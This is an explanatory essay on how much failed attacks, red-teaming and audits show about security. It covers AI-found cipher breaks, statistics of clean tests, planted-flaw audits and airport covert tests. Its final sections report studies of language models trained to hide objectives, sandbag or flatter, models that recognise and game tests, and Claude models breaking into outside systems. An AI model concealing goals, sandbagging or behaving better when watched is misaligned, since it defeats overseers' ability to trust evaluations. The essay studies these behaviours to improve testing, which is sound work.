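*AI Broke a NIST Candidate. Not Your Encryption* argues that the process worked as designed. Researchers found the flaw before NIST had standardised HAWK, in the part of the design that NIST had asked them to examine, and no company had to replace anything. Human researchers were also close to finding an attack. In Leiden University's *AI helps uncover weakness in cryptographic method of Leiden researchers*, van Gent says that only one modest step had been missing, and Léo Ducas, one of HAWK's designers, recalls three or four earlier attacks that came very close. On 30 July, two days after Anthropic's announcement, two researchers in Bordeaux, Mureau and Pellet-Mary (2026), submitted a weaker attack to the cryptography archive ePrint in *Dimension Reduction for SVP in Hawk*. For HAWK-512 it needs searches in 385 dimensions, fewer than the 513 of earlier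 human work but more than Anthropic's 257.

The same facts also suggest that expert review can miss an attack for years. HAWK had been public since 2022 and had passed two rounds of expert review, although its own designers were familiar with most of the ingredients of the attack. A researcher on the forum disclosed a draft, dated 17 July, of a separate attack found with OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which used different mathematics and also led to a problem in 385 dimensions. Reviewers had missed simpler problems too. HAWK's software hardly checks whether a public key is valid, and *Weak Keys Break the BUFF Security of HAWK* (Dao, 2026) uses this to refute the specification's claim to several additional security properties.

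A case similar to HAWK involved McEliece, an encryption scheme from a different branch of mathematics. Until May 2024, an institute in the United Arab Emirates offered cash prizes for breaking practice versions of McEliece, and the hardest one anybody solved in time was TII-83. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (Saarinen, 2026) reported that a method discovered with AI had solved TII-252 in about six minutes on a laptop. The method suits particular settings and does not threaten the standardised version of McEliece, but the result showed that the unclaimed prizes had been poor evidence that those challenges were hard.

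The first reading is right about the procedure, which kept a weak scheme out of use. The second is right about the evidence available in May, when NIST advanced HAWK. Surviving an attack should raise confidence in a scheme only to the extent that the attackers would probably have found a flaw if one existed, and few people had studied the particular mathematical problem HAWK relies on. Green thinks the same is true of public-key cryptography in general, including older schemes such as RSA.

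Testing continues after an algorithm wins a competition. In November 2026 Anthropic shared a quantum algorithm for some of the lattice problems related to two NIST standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA. A group of cryptographers concluded in CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the algorithm would need well over 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against those standards, vastly more computation than earlier attacks. They recommended continuing to adopt the standards, but expected the attack to improve and urged NIST to standardise alternatives with different foundations.

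### Why the method suits ciphers

A cipher is small enough for its designers to publish in full, so an attacker with a laptop has the same cipher as every user. Its security claim is a number, so attackers know what they have to beat. If they recover a key, they can prove it by decrypting or signing a message, and no committee has to judge whether the result is serious. Amazon and Anthropic had nothing comparable when they disagreed about Fable 5.

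Cryptographers can also attack weakened versions of a design to learn something about the full one. AES with fewer rounds and HAWK-256, a smaller version of the HAWK signature scheme, were both targets attackers could break, and they gave everyone else an early measure of the attackers' progress. Competition entrants are skilled attackers with a reason to break their rivals' designs, and journals and conferences are willing to publish the results.

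Attacks that nobody can run are much harder to check. Two Anthropic researchers, neither of them a cryptographer, needed nearly a month to become confident in the AES result that Mythos produced in a week. In June 2026, *Cryptanalysis of HAWK* (Nelson, Limbrey et al., 2026) described a far more damaging attack on HAWK that depended on four unproven assumptions. Saarinen tried to implement it with the help of two AI models. In the smallest test, 17 of 2,467 attempts succeeded, but at twice the dimension none of 51 did, and within ten days he traced the problem to one of the assumptions. He now argues that anyone who announces an attack found with AI should supply either a proof that a computer can check or a working demonstration on a smaller version.

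Public checking also depends on publication. *AI found critical cryptography flaws but the labs won't say where* (BagheeraAltered, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are withholding some of their recent findings.

### Standards with fewer attackers

Many ciphers come into use without a public competition. LEA, a cipher for small, low-power devices, is in an ISO standard but did not go through a NIST competition. The best previously published attack on 13 of its 24 rounds needed 2⁹⁸ pairs of messages and 2⁸⁶ operations, far too many to be practical. Anthropic reports that Mythos found an attack on 13 rounds that needs fewer than 2³⁰ messages and takes less than an hour on a desktop computer.

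In a few months of work, the same model made a small improvement to the best attack on shortened AES and turned a theoretical attack on shortened LEA into a practical one. The most likely explanation is that human attackers had already found most of what there was to find in AES but had left much more to find in LEA. Another possible explanation is that LEA's design suits the model's methods better than that of AES. The full LEA cipher is still unbroken.

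Designs that outsiders have hardly tried to break can be far less secure. In *Breaking the KAZ Suite*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) examined four schemes submitted to Malaysia's standardisation programme, MySEAL 2.0, and broke all four at every proposed strength in under a second on a laptop.

Entering a competition doesn't guarantee a design much attention either, because attackers lose interest in designs that NIST has dropped. *Measuring LLMs' Ability to Perform Cryptanalysis* (2026) reports that AI models found previously unknown flaws in two former NIST candidates, SpoC and KINDI. The SpoC attack recovers the complete key of the full-strength cipher after two queries. SpoC fits Schneier's warning about ciphers that few people have a reason to attack.

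Outsiders can seldom tell a little-tested cipher from a well-tested one by reading the published record. Aumasson notes that cryptographers have spent thousands of hours attacking the established ciphers and that most of this work failed and so was never published. The cryptographers who assessed Anthropic's lattice results asked AI companies to report what they had tried, which systems they had failed to break and how much effort they had spent on each.

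## What follows when nobody breaks the system

The cryptographers who asked AI companies to list the systems they had failed to break wanted those failures as evidence. A failed attack is some evidence that a system is secure, but it rarely proves it. In 1970 the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra made the same point about ordinary program errors, arguing that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. According to *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence*, he allowed some exceptions, such as a function with a finite number of inputs, which a tester could prove correct by trying them all. Someone who tries all 10,000 codes on a four-digit lock knows which ones open it. But nobody can try every prompt on a language model or every key of a modern cipher, so testers must draw conclusions from a small sample.

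### The rule of three

Suppose a system fails on each use with probability *p*, and *n* independent trials produce no failures. The chance of such a clean record is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If *p* were large, the record would be an implausible stroke of luck. Statisticians usually draw the line at a 5% chance, and solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule of three to surgeons, credited it to Hanley and limited it to samples of more than 30. Under this rule, a surgeon who has performed an operation 100 times without a death can be 95% confident only that the death rate is below about 3%.

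After 3,000 clean trials, the upper limit on the failure rate is 0.1%. If people use the system a million times a day, the result is consistent with up to 1,000 failures a day.

Treating the limit as an estimate of the failure rate can lead to bad decisions. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that cautious upper limits may backfire in later calculations. For example, suppose a new filter stopped all 300 attacks in a test, while the old filter let through 6 of 3,000. The rule gives the new filter a limit of 1%, five times the old filter's observed rate of 0.2%. A developer comparing those numbers would keep the old filter, although the new one had no failures in its test. The paper recommends using whatever else is known about the system and considering the full range of plausible rates.

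### Why attackers are not a random sample

The rule of three applies only if the trials resemble later use. Attackers choose inputs they expect to work and learn from each attempt, so they may find a flaw that 3,000 random prompts would miss. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) points out that failures that seemed negligible during training can become common under jailbreaks.

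If a red team makes 3,000 attempts and all fail, it cannot conclude that fewer than 0.1% of future attacks will succeed. Many of the attempts may have been variations on one idea, and future attackers may have different ideas. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) describes a trade-off in automated red-teaming. The search finds severe failures by moving towards prompts that cause them, so its results do not measure how often those failures would occur in ordinary use.

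### How much a clean test should change an opinion

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence, suits a red team better. Let *q* be the probability, before the test, that the system has a flaw that would refute the security claim. Let *d* be the probability that the team would find such a flaw if it existed. If the team never reports a flaw that isn't there, the probability that a flaw remains after a clean test is

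*q*(1 − *d*) / (1 − *qd*).

If 80 of 100 systems have a flaw, *q* is 0.8. A team with a 50% chance of finding each flaw misses 40. It gives clean reports to those 40 systems and the 20 sound ones, so 67% of its 60 clean reports are wrong. A team with a 95% chance misses four, and 17% of its clean reports are wrong.

| Chance that the team would find a flaw | Chance of a flaw after a clean test, if it was 50% before | If it was 80% before | If it was 99% before |
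|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 33% | 67% | 98% |
| 95% | 5% | 17% | 83% |
| 99% | 1% | 4% | 50% |

The last column is the most relevant to AI safeguards. AISI has found a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, so a developer has little reason to start with a *q* much below 99% against attackers of that skill. Even if a team with a 95% chance of success fails to break such a system, the system probably has a universal jailbreak.

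The conclusion then depends on *d*, which testers rarely know. It varies with their skill, time, tools and access, and they can easily overestimate it, as the long survival of SIKE and HAWK showed. Planting known flaws gives an estimate of *d*, at least for flaws of the same kind.

Hiring a second team helps less than it seems to. If two teams each had an independent 50% chance of finding a flaw, two clean reports would reduce the probability of a flaw from 80% to 50%. But a flaw that the first team missed is more likely than average to be difficult to find, so the second team will probably miss it too. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, describe the same effect in programs that separate groups write for the same task in the hope that they will fail on different inputs. In experiments, the programs failed together more often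 than independence would predict, partly because some inputs were difficult for every group. Two red teams that have read the same papers and use the same tools may add little to each other's results.

The value of *d* also goes out of date. A team might have had a 95% chance of finding any flaw that attackers could exploit at the time. If new tools later let attackers exploit other kinds of flaw, the same test may have had only a 50% chance of catching what they can now use. With *q* still at 80%, the chance of a flaw after a clean report rises from 17% to 67%, although nobody has changed the system.

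### The limits of testing for very high reliability

Aviation engineers long ago reached the limits of what failure-free tests can show, even though their software can fail without any attacker. A common requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. This is less extreme than it sounds. Littlewood and Strigini note that at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years.

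In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli calculated how long engineers would have to test a system before seeing a failure, if it had a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. Testing one copy would take about 1.1 million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would take 114 years, and engineers can rarely afford more than ten.

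Repairing each fault as it appears doesn't avoid the problem. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would need to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation target, and finding the last of them would take about 340,000 years. Faults that cause frequent failures appear early, so each later fault takes longer to find and repairing it improves the program less. In data on some large systems that Littlewood and Strigini cite, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of use.

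Littlewood and Strigini also worked out what a clean record should mean to someone with no other knowledge of a program. If it has run for *t* hours without failing, the probability that it will survive another *s* hours is

*t* / (*t* + *s*).

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of surviving the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of surviving the next 9,000. An observer must watch a billion failure-free hours to have even odds of a billion more. The observer could instead start with a stronger belief that the program is reliable, but then most of the confidence comes from that belief and very little from the test.

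Some products are that reliable. US telephone switches reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990. But the proof came from years of use across many switches, too late to help decide whether to release a product. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, while recognising that such testing can hardly demonstrate ultra-high reliability.

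A developer may learn far more from an hour of red-teaming than from an hour of ordinary use, because the team concentrates on inputs likely to cause trouble. But nobody knows how many hours of ordinary use an hour of red-teaming is equivalent to, so a developer can't use it to support a failure rate such as one failure in a billion hours.

### Estimating what testers have not yet seen

Testers learn more from a clean test if they record everything the system did, not only whether it failed. Software testers often use a fuzzer, a program that feeds huge numbers of random or slightly altered inputs to other software and checks for crashes. In *STADS*, Marcel Böhme (2018) compared the fuzzer to an ecologist who collects insects in a rainforest. If many species in the collection appear only once, the forest probably contains many more the ecologist has not seen.

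The Good–Turing estimate gives the approximate chance that the next specimen will belong to a new species. It is the number of species seen exactly once divided by the number of specimens. This works because a specimen picked at random from the collection would be a new discovery, compared with the rest, only if no other specimen belonged to its species. The share of such specimens therefore indicates how often new discoveries still happen.

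Böhme ran a fuzzer on libjpeg-turbo, a software library that many browsers use to read images. Each path through the program's instructions counted as a "species". After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, the fuzzer had found no crashes, but it had taken 447 paths only once. The chance that the next input would take a new path was therefore about 447 in 63.6 million, or seven in a million. After 24 hours, that chance had fallen to less than one in a million. A crash would also have been new behaviour, so these figures are rough upper limits on the chance that the next input would crash the program.

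If the inputs had been independent, the rule of three would have given a much smaller limit after 12 hours, about five in 100 million. The Good–Turing estimate is useful instead for indicating how much of the program the fuzzer has yet to explore. A tester who saw the number of paths reached by only one input fall from 447 to 95 in the second 12 hours would know that continuing the same search was becoming less worthwhile.

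The estimate covers only inputs that this fuzzer can generate. It also assumes that the sampling method stays fixed, whereas many fuzzers use what they have found to choose their next inputs. *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* explains that testers cannot directly estimate the remaining risk for these adaptive fuzzers.

Even with random sampling, the estimate can be badly wrong if one input reveals many connected pieces of code at once. Lee and Böhme (2025), in *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis*, illustrate this with an imaginary program in which the hundredth input enters a long, rarely used branch. The number of code elements seen only once jumps from 4 to 1,021. Dividing by 100 inputs gives 10.21, which cannot be a probability. Their method instead counts the inputs that reached at least one such element. Only three did, so the estimate becomes 3%. On real programs, their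 method had about a fifth of the usual method's median error. The usual method mostly overstated the risk, which is the safer error, but a tester who used it to decide when to stop would have wasted seven times as much time.

A red team could borrow the idea by recording which members thought of each method of attack. If most methods were each thought of by only one member, other people would probably have thought of more. If every new member only repeated methods already on the list, the team would have nearly run out of its own ideas, though an outsider might still have others.

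### Forecasting rare failures of AI models

A language model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a test that records one answer per prompt misses rare failures. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) put 313 harmful requests to five small open models without using jailbreaks. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of the requests when the researchers took only its most likely answer. When they drew 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

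An automatic judge flagged answers as harmful, and over so many answers its mistakes could matter. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, those mistakes alone would affect 63% of the requests. But it flagged answers to only 18% of the requests to another model, Olmo-3-7B, so its mistakes probably explain only a small part of the result for Llama.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the researchers sampled from an unsafe version of the model instead. They made this version by altering the model's internal activity so that it gave harmful answers more often. They then weighted each harmful answer by how likely the original model was to give it, compared with the unsafe version. If the unsafe version was 1,000 times as likely to give a certain answer, that answer counted as a thousandth of a failure. With 500 samples they could estimate risks of around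 one in 10,000, whereas 500 answers from the original model would usually contain no failures. The method requires white-box access. The researchers also found that innocent rewording of a request could change the risk by several orders of magnitude, so an estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk of another.

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) had earlier forecast the risk from untried prompts. They measured how likely each prompt in a small test was to produce a harmful answer, took the ten most dangerous, and examined how quickly the risk rose towards the top of the list. After a mathematical transformation, the points lay close to a straight line, which the researchers extended to predict how dangerous the worst prompt in a much larger set would be. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk among 90,000, 86% of their forecasts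 about misuse were within a factor of ten of the true value. That is accurate enough to warn a developer of trouble, but a risk limit set ten times too low could still mislead them. The forecasts also assume that future prompts come from the same source as the test prompts, and the researchers acknowledge that real attackers may adapt.

Even without an attacker, the choice of prompts affects the result. Eshra and colleagues estimated how often models produce extremely long or repetitive answers, which waste computing power, by breaking each rare event into more common steps. If one random prompt in ten produces a long answer, and one in ten of those produces a very long one, the chance of a very long answer is one in 100. Adding steps allows estimates of rarer events, and the method needed as few as 200 tests. But the estimates varied substantially with how the researchers generated random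 prompts, and they advise against treating the estimates as rates in actual use.

Some methods fail more dangerously because they underestimate risk. For events with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, Parulekar and Liu found that a search through possible inputs often finds no example of the event and returns an estimate of exactly zero. They suggest that people who audit catastrophic risks may prefer a method that tends to overestimate the probability.

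Developers can get more realistic prompts from their own users. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying past conversations with a new model in place of the old one. Its predictions of how often undesirable behaviour would occur were typically off by a factor of 1.5, and the worst were off by a factor of around ten. The method cannot measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Such behaviour could still occur almost 5,000 times a day in a service that handles a billion messages a day. OpenAI therefore presents the method as an addition to red-teaming, not a replacement. Most past users weren't attacking the model, and any attacks in their conversations were aimed at an older one.

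### Do flaws run out?

If a system has only a few flaws, finding and fixing them should soon leave attackers with nothing to exploit, but fixing a few out of thousands makes little difference. In *Is finding security holes a good idea?* (2004), the security researcher Eric Rescorla examined whether the large effort put into finding flaws was improving software. His data could not rule out that people kept finding flaws in a given program at a constant rate for long periods.

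Rescorla's argument depended partly on how often flaws are rediscovered. If a well-meaning researcher finds a flaw and tells nobody, the flaw does no harm until someone else finds it. When a program has many flaws, two people may seldom find the same one, so repairing the one the researcher found prevents few attacks. Cramer (2004) objected in *Re*, a reply on a security mailing list, that Rescorla had assumed a very low chance of rediscovery. Another critic said that in his experience different people tended to find the same bugs. Rescorla replied that the extent of rediscovery was an open question.

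Ozment (2005), in *The Likelihood of Vulnerability Rediscovery and the Social Utility of Vulnerability Hunting*, found signs that flaws were running out in OpenBSD, a free operating system. He and Stuart Schechter repeated the analysis with more data in *Milk or Wine* (2006). They still found depletion, but it started later and was slower than Ozment had predicted.

These results can be reconciled because the number of reports depends on both how many flaws remain and how much effort goes into finding them. If half the flaws are gone but twice as many people are searching, reports can continue at the same rate. Flaws may therefore be slowly running out even when the rate is constant, and a falling rate may only mean that researchers have moved to another program.

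The surge in vulnerability reports in 2026 illustrates how much the number of flaws found depends on the effort spent looking. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reported that the year's total had passed 100,000 by mid-November. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. Some of the flaws must be in new code, but such a large increase in one year suggests that earlier searchers had missed many. For much widely used software, the low number of flaws reported before 2026 was more a sign that searches were missing flaws than that few existed.

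A flaw that a red team finds stays in the system until someone repairs it. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine reported VulnCheck's count of the flaws in Anthropic's public list of those found with AI. VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that had been reported to the software's maintainers. Repairs can also introduce new faults. Littlewood and Strigini complained that most models of how reliability improves assume perfect repairs, although one bad repair can make a program less reliable than before. A developer who fixes every flaw a red team found should therefore test the repaired version before claiming that it is safer.

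### What a proof can add

Böhme contrasts a fuzzer with a verifier, a program that checks mathematically whether software can violate a stated rule. If the verifier finishes without finding a violation, no input can cause one, but a fuzzer that finds nothing after a year gives no such guarantee.

The guarantee depends on the proof being correct. People make mistakes in proofs, and the software that produces or checks them can be wrong too. A faulty proof is worse than an imprecise measurement in one respect, because it doesn't show how wrong it is, and the system's real failure rate could be very low or very high. Littlewood and Strigini expected better techniques to greatly reduce this problem.

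They thought a more fundamental problem was that a proof applies to a formal description of a system and its surroundings, and the real system may differ from that description. In July 2017 a thief stole $31 million in the cryptocurrency system Ethereum, although researchers had formally verified the underlying protocol as cryptographically sound. The flaw was in the software that implemented it. A bridge engineer can allow for such differences by making the bridge stronger than the calculations require, but programmers have no comparable way to add a safety margin to software.

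Cryptographic proofs usually also assume that some mathematical problem is hard, and the one HAWK relies on turned out to be easier than its designers had thought.

The formal description may leave out what the owner cares about. A programmer could probably prove that the output filter Deep and colleagues tested blocks every exact copy of a secret, but the proof would not cover a password spelled backwards. For safeguards against dangerous advice, nobody has a formal definition of "dangerous" on which to base a proof.

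Proof is most useful for small components with precisely defined functions, such as a password filter or the code that checks a signature. A red team has little reason to spend weeks on attacks that a sound proof excludes. It can concentrate instead on how programmers implemented the design, what the proof assumed, and whether the proof's definition of a break matches the security claim.

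## Testing the testers with planted flaws

The value of a clean report depends on the chance that the reviewers would have found a flaw if one existed. A system's owner can measure that chance by planting flaws, giving the system to reviewers who haven't been told what the flaws are, and counting how many of them the reviewers report.

### Estimating how many flaws remain

In the early 1970s Harlan Mills, a computer scientist at IBM, proposed using planted errors to estimate how many real ones a program contains. If an engineer plants 20 bugs and testers find 12, the testers seem to find about 60% of bugs. If they also report nine real bugs, those nine are probably about 60% of the real ones. The program therefore had about 15 real bugs, and six remain. In general, if testers find *s* of *S* planted flaws and *n* real ones, the estimated number of real flaws is

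*N* ≈ *n* × *S*/*s*.

With numbers this small, the estimate is very rough. Testers who find 12 of 20 planted bugs could have a true detection rate between about 36% and 81%, at 95% confidence. The program could therefore have had between 11 and 25 real bugs, with between two and 16 still unfound.

When testers find no real flaws, the formula gives zero whether they found 19 of the 20 planted flaws or only one. The detection rate is then the useful number.

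Testers can also estimate how many flaws they missed without planting any. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population by marking the animals they catch, releasing them, and counting how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. *Capture-recapture in software inspections after 10 years research* (2004) dates the method's use in software inspection to 1992. Two teams search the same program separately. If one finds 20 flaws and the other 15, with 10 in common, the second team found half of the first team's flaws. Its 15 flaws are then probably about half of the total, which suggests there are about 30. The teams have found 25 different flaws between them, so about five remain.

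Both methods can badly underestimate the danger. Mills's method assumes that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones. If the testers found 60% of the planted bugs but only 30% of the real ones, and nine real bugs in all, 21 real bugs would remain instead of the estimated six. Planted flaws are likely to be too easy to find, because nobody can plant a kind of flaw that they haven't thought of. An engineer could reinsert real flaws that the developer has already repaired, but somebody managed to find those too.

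The two-team method similarly gives too low an estimate when both teams think alike. If the program contains 30 flaws that either team might find and 30 more that neither would notice, the estimate is still 30. The estimate is far too high if the teams divide the work, because a team that searches only the login page and one that searches only the database will find almost none of the same flaws.

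DevelopSense, a software-testing site, objects that testers tend to discover problems in clusters as they learn about a program, and that a count treats all problems as equally important. An attacker may need only one of the remaining flaws. The estimates are therefore more useful for detecting a poor search than for confirming a good one. If two competent teams find few of the same flaws, many more probably remain, but a large overlap may mean only that the teams used the same methods.

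### Covert tests at US airports

The Transportation Security Administration screens passengers at US airports. Undercover testers carry fake explosives and weapons through its checkpoints to learn whether screeners would notice real ones. In one test, a tester set off the metal detector, but the screener who then patted him down missed the fake bomb taped to his back. Fishel, Thomas and colleagues (2015), in *Undercover DHS Tests Find Security Failures at US Airports*, reported that screeners had failed 67 of 70 such tests. Even with this small sample, the true detection rate was probably below about 12%, if the tests were typical.

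Those figures leaked from a classified audit by John Roth, the inspector general of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). Roth (2015), in *TSA*, told Congress that his auditors had no special knowledge or training and had got consistent results at eight airports. The audit does not fit the defence the TSA's administrator had given two years earlier, when he called the testers "super terrorists" who knew the screening procedures exactly and could hide things better than any real terrorist.

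*TSA fails most tests in latest undercover operation at US airports* (Kerley and Cook, 2017) quotes a source familiar with another round of tests, who said that a failure rate of 80% was "in the ballpark". The public summary by the DHS Office of Inspector General (2017) gives no rate but attributes weaknesses to the screeners, their equipment and their procedures.

The TSA also tests its own screeners, and the results depend heavily on keeping the test secret. Zenko's *How Not to Red Team* describes a comparison at 40 airports in which screeners did worse when tested by outside contractors than by local TSA staff. Some airports struggled to find testers the screeners would not recognise.

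The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that the problem persisted. GAO's *Aviation Security* (2019) analysed about 15,600 tests from 2017 and early 2018. At checkpoints, screeners caught more items when local staff ran the tests than when headquarters teams ran the same scenarios. The gap exceeded the TSA's limit in all three six-month periods. It stayed within the limit for checked baggage, perhaps because baggage screeners don't see the person who brought the bag.

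GAO's auditors saw how screeners could tell when they were being tested. At one airport, the official in charge of testing stood at the checkpoint. At another, a screener said that colleagues often recognised the test bag because local staff used the same one every time. About 80 local teams also assembled their own fake bombs, so some tests were easier than others.

Another TSA office took more care. It chose airports at random, used identical fake bombs and gave its testers cover stories. It told an airport's security director only shortly before starting, tested several checkpoints at once and left after the first round, because screeners quickly warn each other. Even careful secrecy can fail. According to Defense Daily, a 2009 inspector general's report examined a message to TSA staff that gave away the testers' methods and appearance. A TSA official tried to recall the message within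 14 minutes but never told the inspector general about the leak.

The TSA was slow to act on what its tests found. GAO found that by September 2018 the agency had not formally resolved any of the nine vulnerabilities its inspectors had submitted to its repair process since 2015. CBS News' *A security warning, buried* reported in March 2026 that DHS had restricted a key finding from the latest covert tests to 13 people, none of them in the TSA's leadership.

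### Papers with deliberate errors

Scientific journals send papers to reviewers, researchers who look for errors and advise the editor whether to publish. In 1998 Fiona Godlee and two colleagues tested reviewers at the *BMJ*, a British medical journal. They took a paper that the journal had accepted, added eight weaknesses and sent it to 420 reviewers, of whom 221 returned a report. On average, they commented on two of the eight. None noticed more than five, and 16% noticed none. Hiding the authors' names from reviewers made no significant difference, nor did asking reviewers to sign their reports.

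One group of reviewers did not know they were in a study, and their results did not differ significantly from the others'. Knowing about a test seems to help referees less than it helps airport screeners, because a referee still has to find the errors, while a screener who recognises the test bag knows where to look.

In *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) reported a larger trial with 607 *BMJ* reviewers. Each reviewer received three papers, each containing nine major and five minor errors. Some reviewers were trained between papers, either in person or with a self-taught package. On average, reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. The training had only a slight effect.

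Trisha Greenhalgh, a professor of primary health care at Oxford, objected that counting the errors referees report misjudges their work. She had unknowingly reviewed one of the *BMJ*'s test papers and told the editors that it had several fatal flaws. She listed three and offered more, but they never asked. An experimenter who counted her comments would have recorded the other errors as missed. Richard Smith, the journal's former editor, replied that most reviewers still fail to spot most errors, including some egregious ones.

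Greenhalgh's objection is fair for reviewers who reject a paper, since three fatal flaws are enough to reject it. But in the 2008 trial, reviewers who did not reject the papers found fewer errors than those who did, even though they had no reason to stop after the first fatal flaw. The most commonly noticed error, and one of the most serious, was a biased method of assigning patients to treatments. More than 60% of the reviewers who rejected a paper mentioned it, compared with fewer than 40% of those who did not reject one.

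Editors usually consult more than one referee. If each referee had an independent 30% chance of finding any given major error, three together would find about 66% of major errors. The true figure is probably lower, because referees tend to notice the same errors, as similar red teams do.

### Hidden behaviour in language models

AI researchers can plant a flaw by training a model to behave badly in a particular way. In March 2025, Samuel Marks and colleagues described a blind audit of a model they had trained to pursue an objective and conceal it. The objective was a form of reward hacking, earning high scores in training without doing what the scores are supposed to measure. Three of the four auditing teams detected it, according to *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026).

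Three successes in four attempts show that such an audit can work, but are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 20% to 99%. A team also cannot repeat the audit once it knows the answer. Sheshadri and colleagues therefore replaced the human auditors with an AI model, Claude Haiku 4.5, which could start each audit without remembering the last.

Researchers trained 56 versions of an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some versions flattered every user, some subtly favoured Russia's interests in policy discussions, and others invented references when asked about AI safety. All had extra training not to disclose their planted behaviour. The auditor questioned each version and then made ten guesses about what was wrong with it, and another model judged whether any guess was right. The researchers repeated every audit 16 times with each set of tools.

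With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor identified the planted behaviour in 35.5% of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0%. It used a helper model to write many varied text openings, which the target continued outside the usual chat format. When the auditor had to write the openings itself, it did no better than with conversation alone, partly because it never used the tool in two-thirds of those audits.

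White-box tools, which inspect or alter the model's internals, raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the versions that were easiest to audit. On versions with the stronger training against confessing, they made the auditor slightly worse. One tool, meant to make the model more honest, reduced the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often led models to admit to faults they didn't have, and the auditor wasted time investigating them.

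Auditors may still need white-box access despite these results. Sheshadri and colleagues note that in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), black-box access was not enough to identify models that sandbagged, or deliberately did badly on tests of ability. The difference is probably due to the kind of flaw, since flattery is visible in a model's answers, while a deliberately wrong answer can look just like an honest mistake. Claude Haiku 4.5 is also a small model, and a stronger auditor might make better use of the same information.

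The way the researchers planted a behaviour strongly affected how easily the auditor found it. Averaged across all the tools, the auditor succeeded in 51.3% of audits on the easiest group of models, which had learned their behaviours from documents describing them. It succeeded in 22.2% on the hardest group, which had learned from example conversations and had the stronger training against confessing. An auditor who had found nine real hidden behaviours would estimate a total of about 18 from the first rate and about 41 from the second. Nobody knows which group, if either, resembles a model that developed a hidden goal by accident. The researchers warn that such a goal might be harder to find than one added by narrow training.

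*ANCHOR* (2026) argues that when existing automated auditors have to play malicious users, they either refuse or fail to get harmful results, so the tested models look safer than they are. If nobody checks the transcripts, an auditor's refusal to attack could be mistaken for a successful defence by the target. *Audit tools of the trade* (2026) adds that an auditor's results can depend on the context it receives. A detection rate measured with one set of instructions may therefore not apply to an audit that uses another, so developers should test for planted flaws with the same kind of audit they intend to rely on.

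### When a model recognises the test

Unlike a cipher, which works the same way whoever attacks it, a language model can sometimes detect from a conversation that someone is testing it. If it then behaves better than usual, the testers get a clean result that doesn't apply to ordinary use, as happened when airport screeners recognised the test bag.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models can often recognise tests. The benchmark uses records of developers' current tests and of ordinary use to measure how reliably a model can tell that it is being tested. It also measures how recognisable each test is, so developers can replace the most obvious ones.

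The researchers found two problems with earlier measurements. First, the choice of models used to produce a benchmark's ordinary conversations accounted for 11.25% of the variation in results, enough to change which models ranked as best at recognising tests. Second, wording that worked well for one model could produce answers close to guesswork from another. A low score may therefore mean only that the researchers used the wrong wording for that model, so a developer who reports that its model rarely recognises tests should show that it tried several wordings.

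A clean result can be much weaker evidence of good behaviour if the model recognises tests. A model that misbehaves in 1% of ordinary conversations has only a 5% chance of getting through 300 tests without misbehaving if it cannot recognise them. That chance rises to 74% if it recognises 90% of tests and always behaves well in those, and if it recognised every test, it could pass any number of them.

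A model that recognises a test does not necessarily behave differently in it. Testers have to compare how the model behaves in tests it recognises with how it behaves in tests it does not, or in real use. OpenAI's method of replaying past conversations may help, because real users wrote the prompts. Models also mistake real systems for parts of a test, as the Claude models did when they broke into outside systems in 2026. Testers therefore cannot dismiss bad behaviour just because the model thought nothing was at stake.

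Researchers can also plant a tendency to behave differently under test and see whether auditors detect it. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work that built such models, and one of their own 14 planted behaviours is similar. The model gave only positive feedback to people who said they worked at Anthropic, and behaved normally with everyone else. An auditor that used only ordinary conversation rarely discovered this. Another tool made the model write the user's side of a conversation, and the model produced imaginary users who claimed to work at Anthropic. The auditor then tested how the model treated such users, and identified the behaviour in 29 of 32 audits, although the audited models had received the weaker training against confessing.

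## Independent review of a developer's written safety argument

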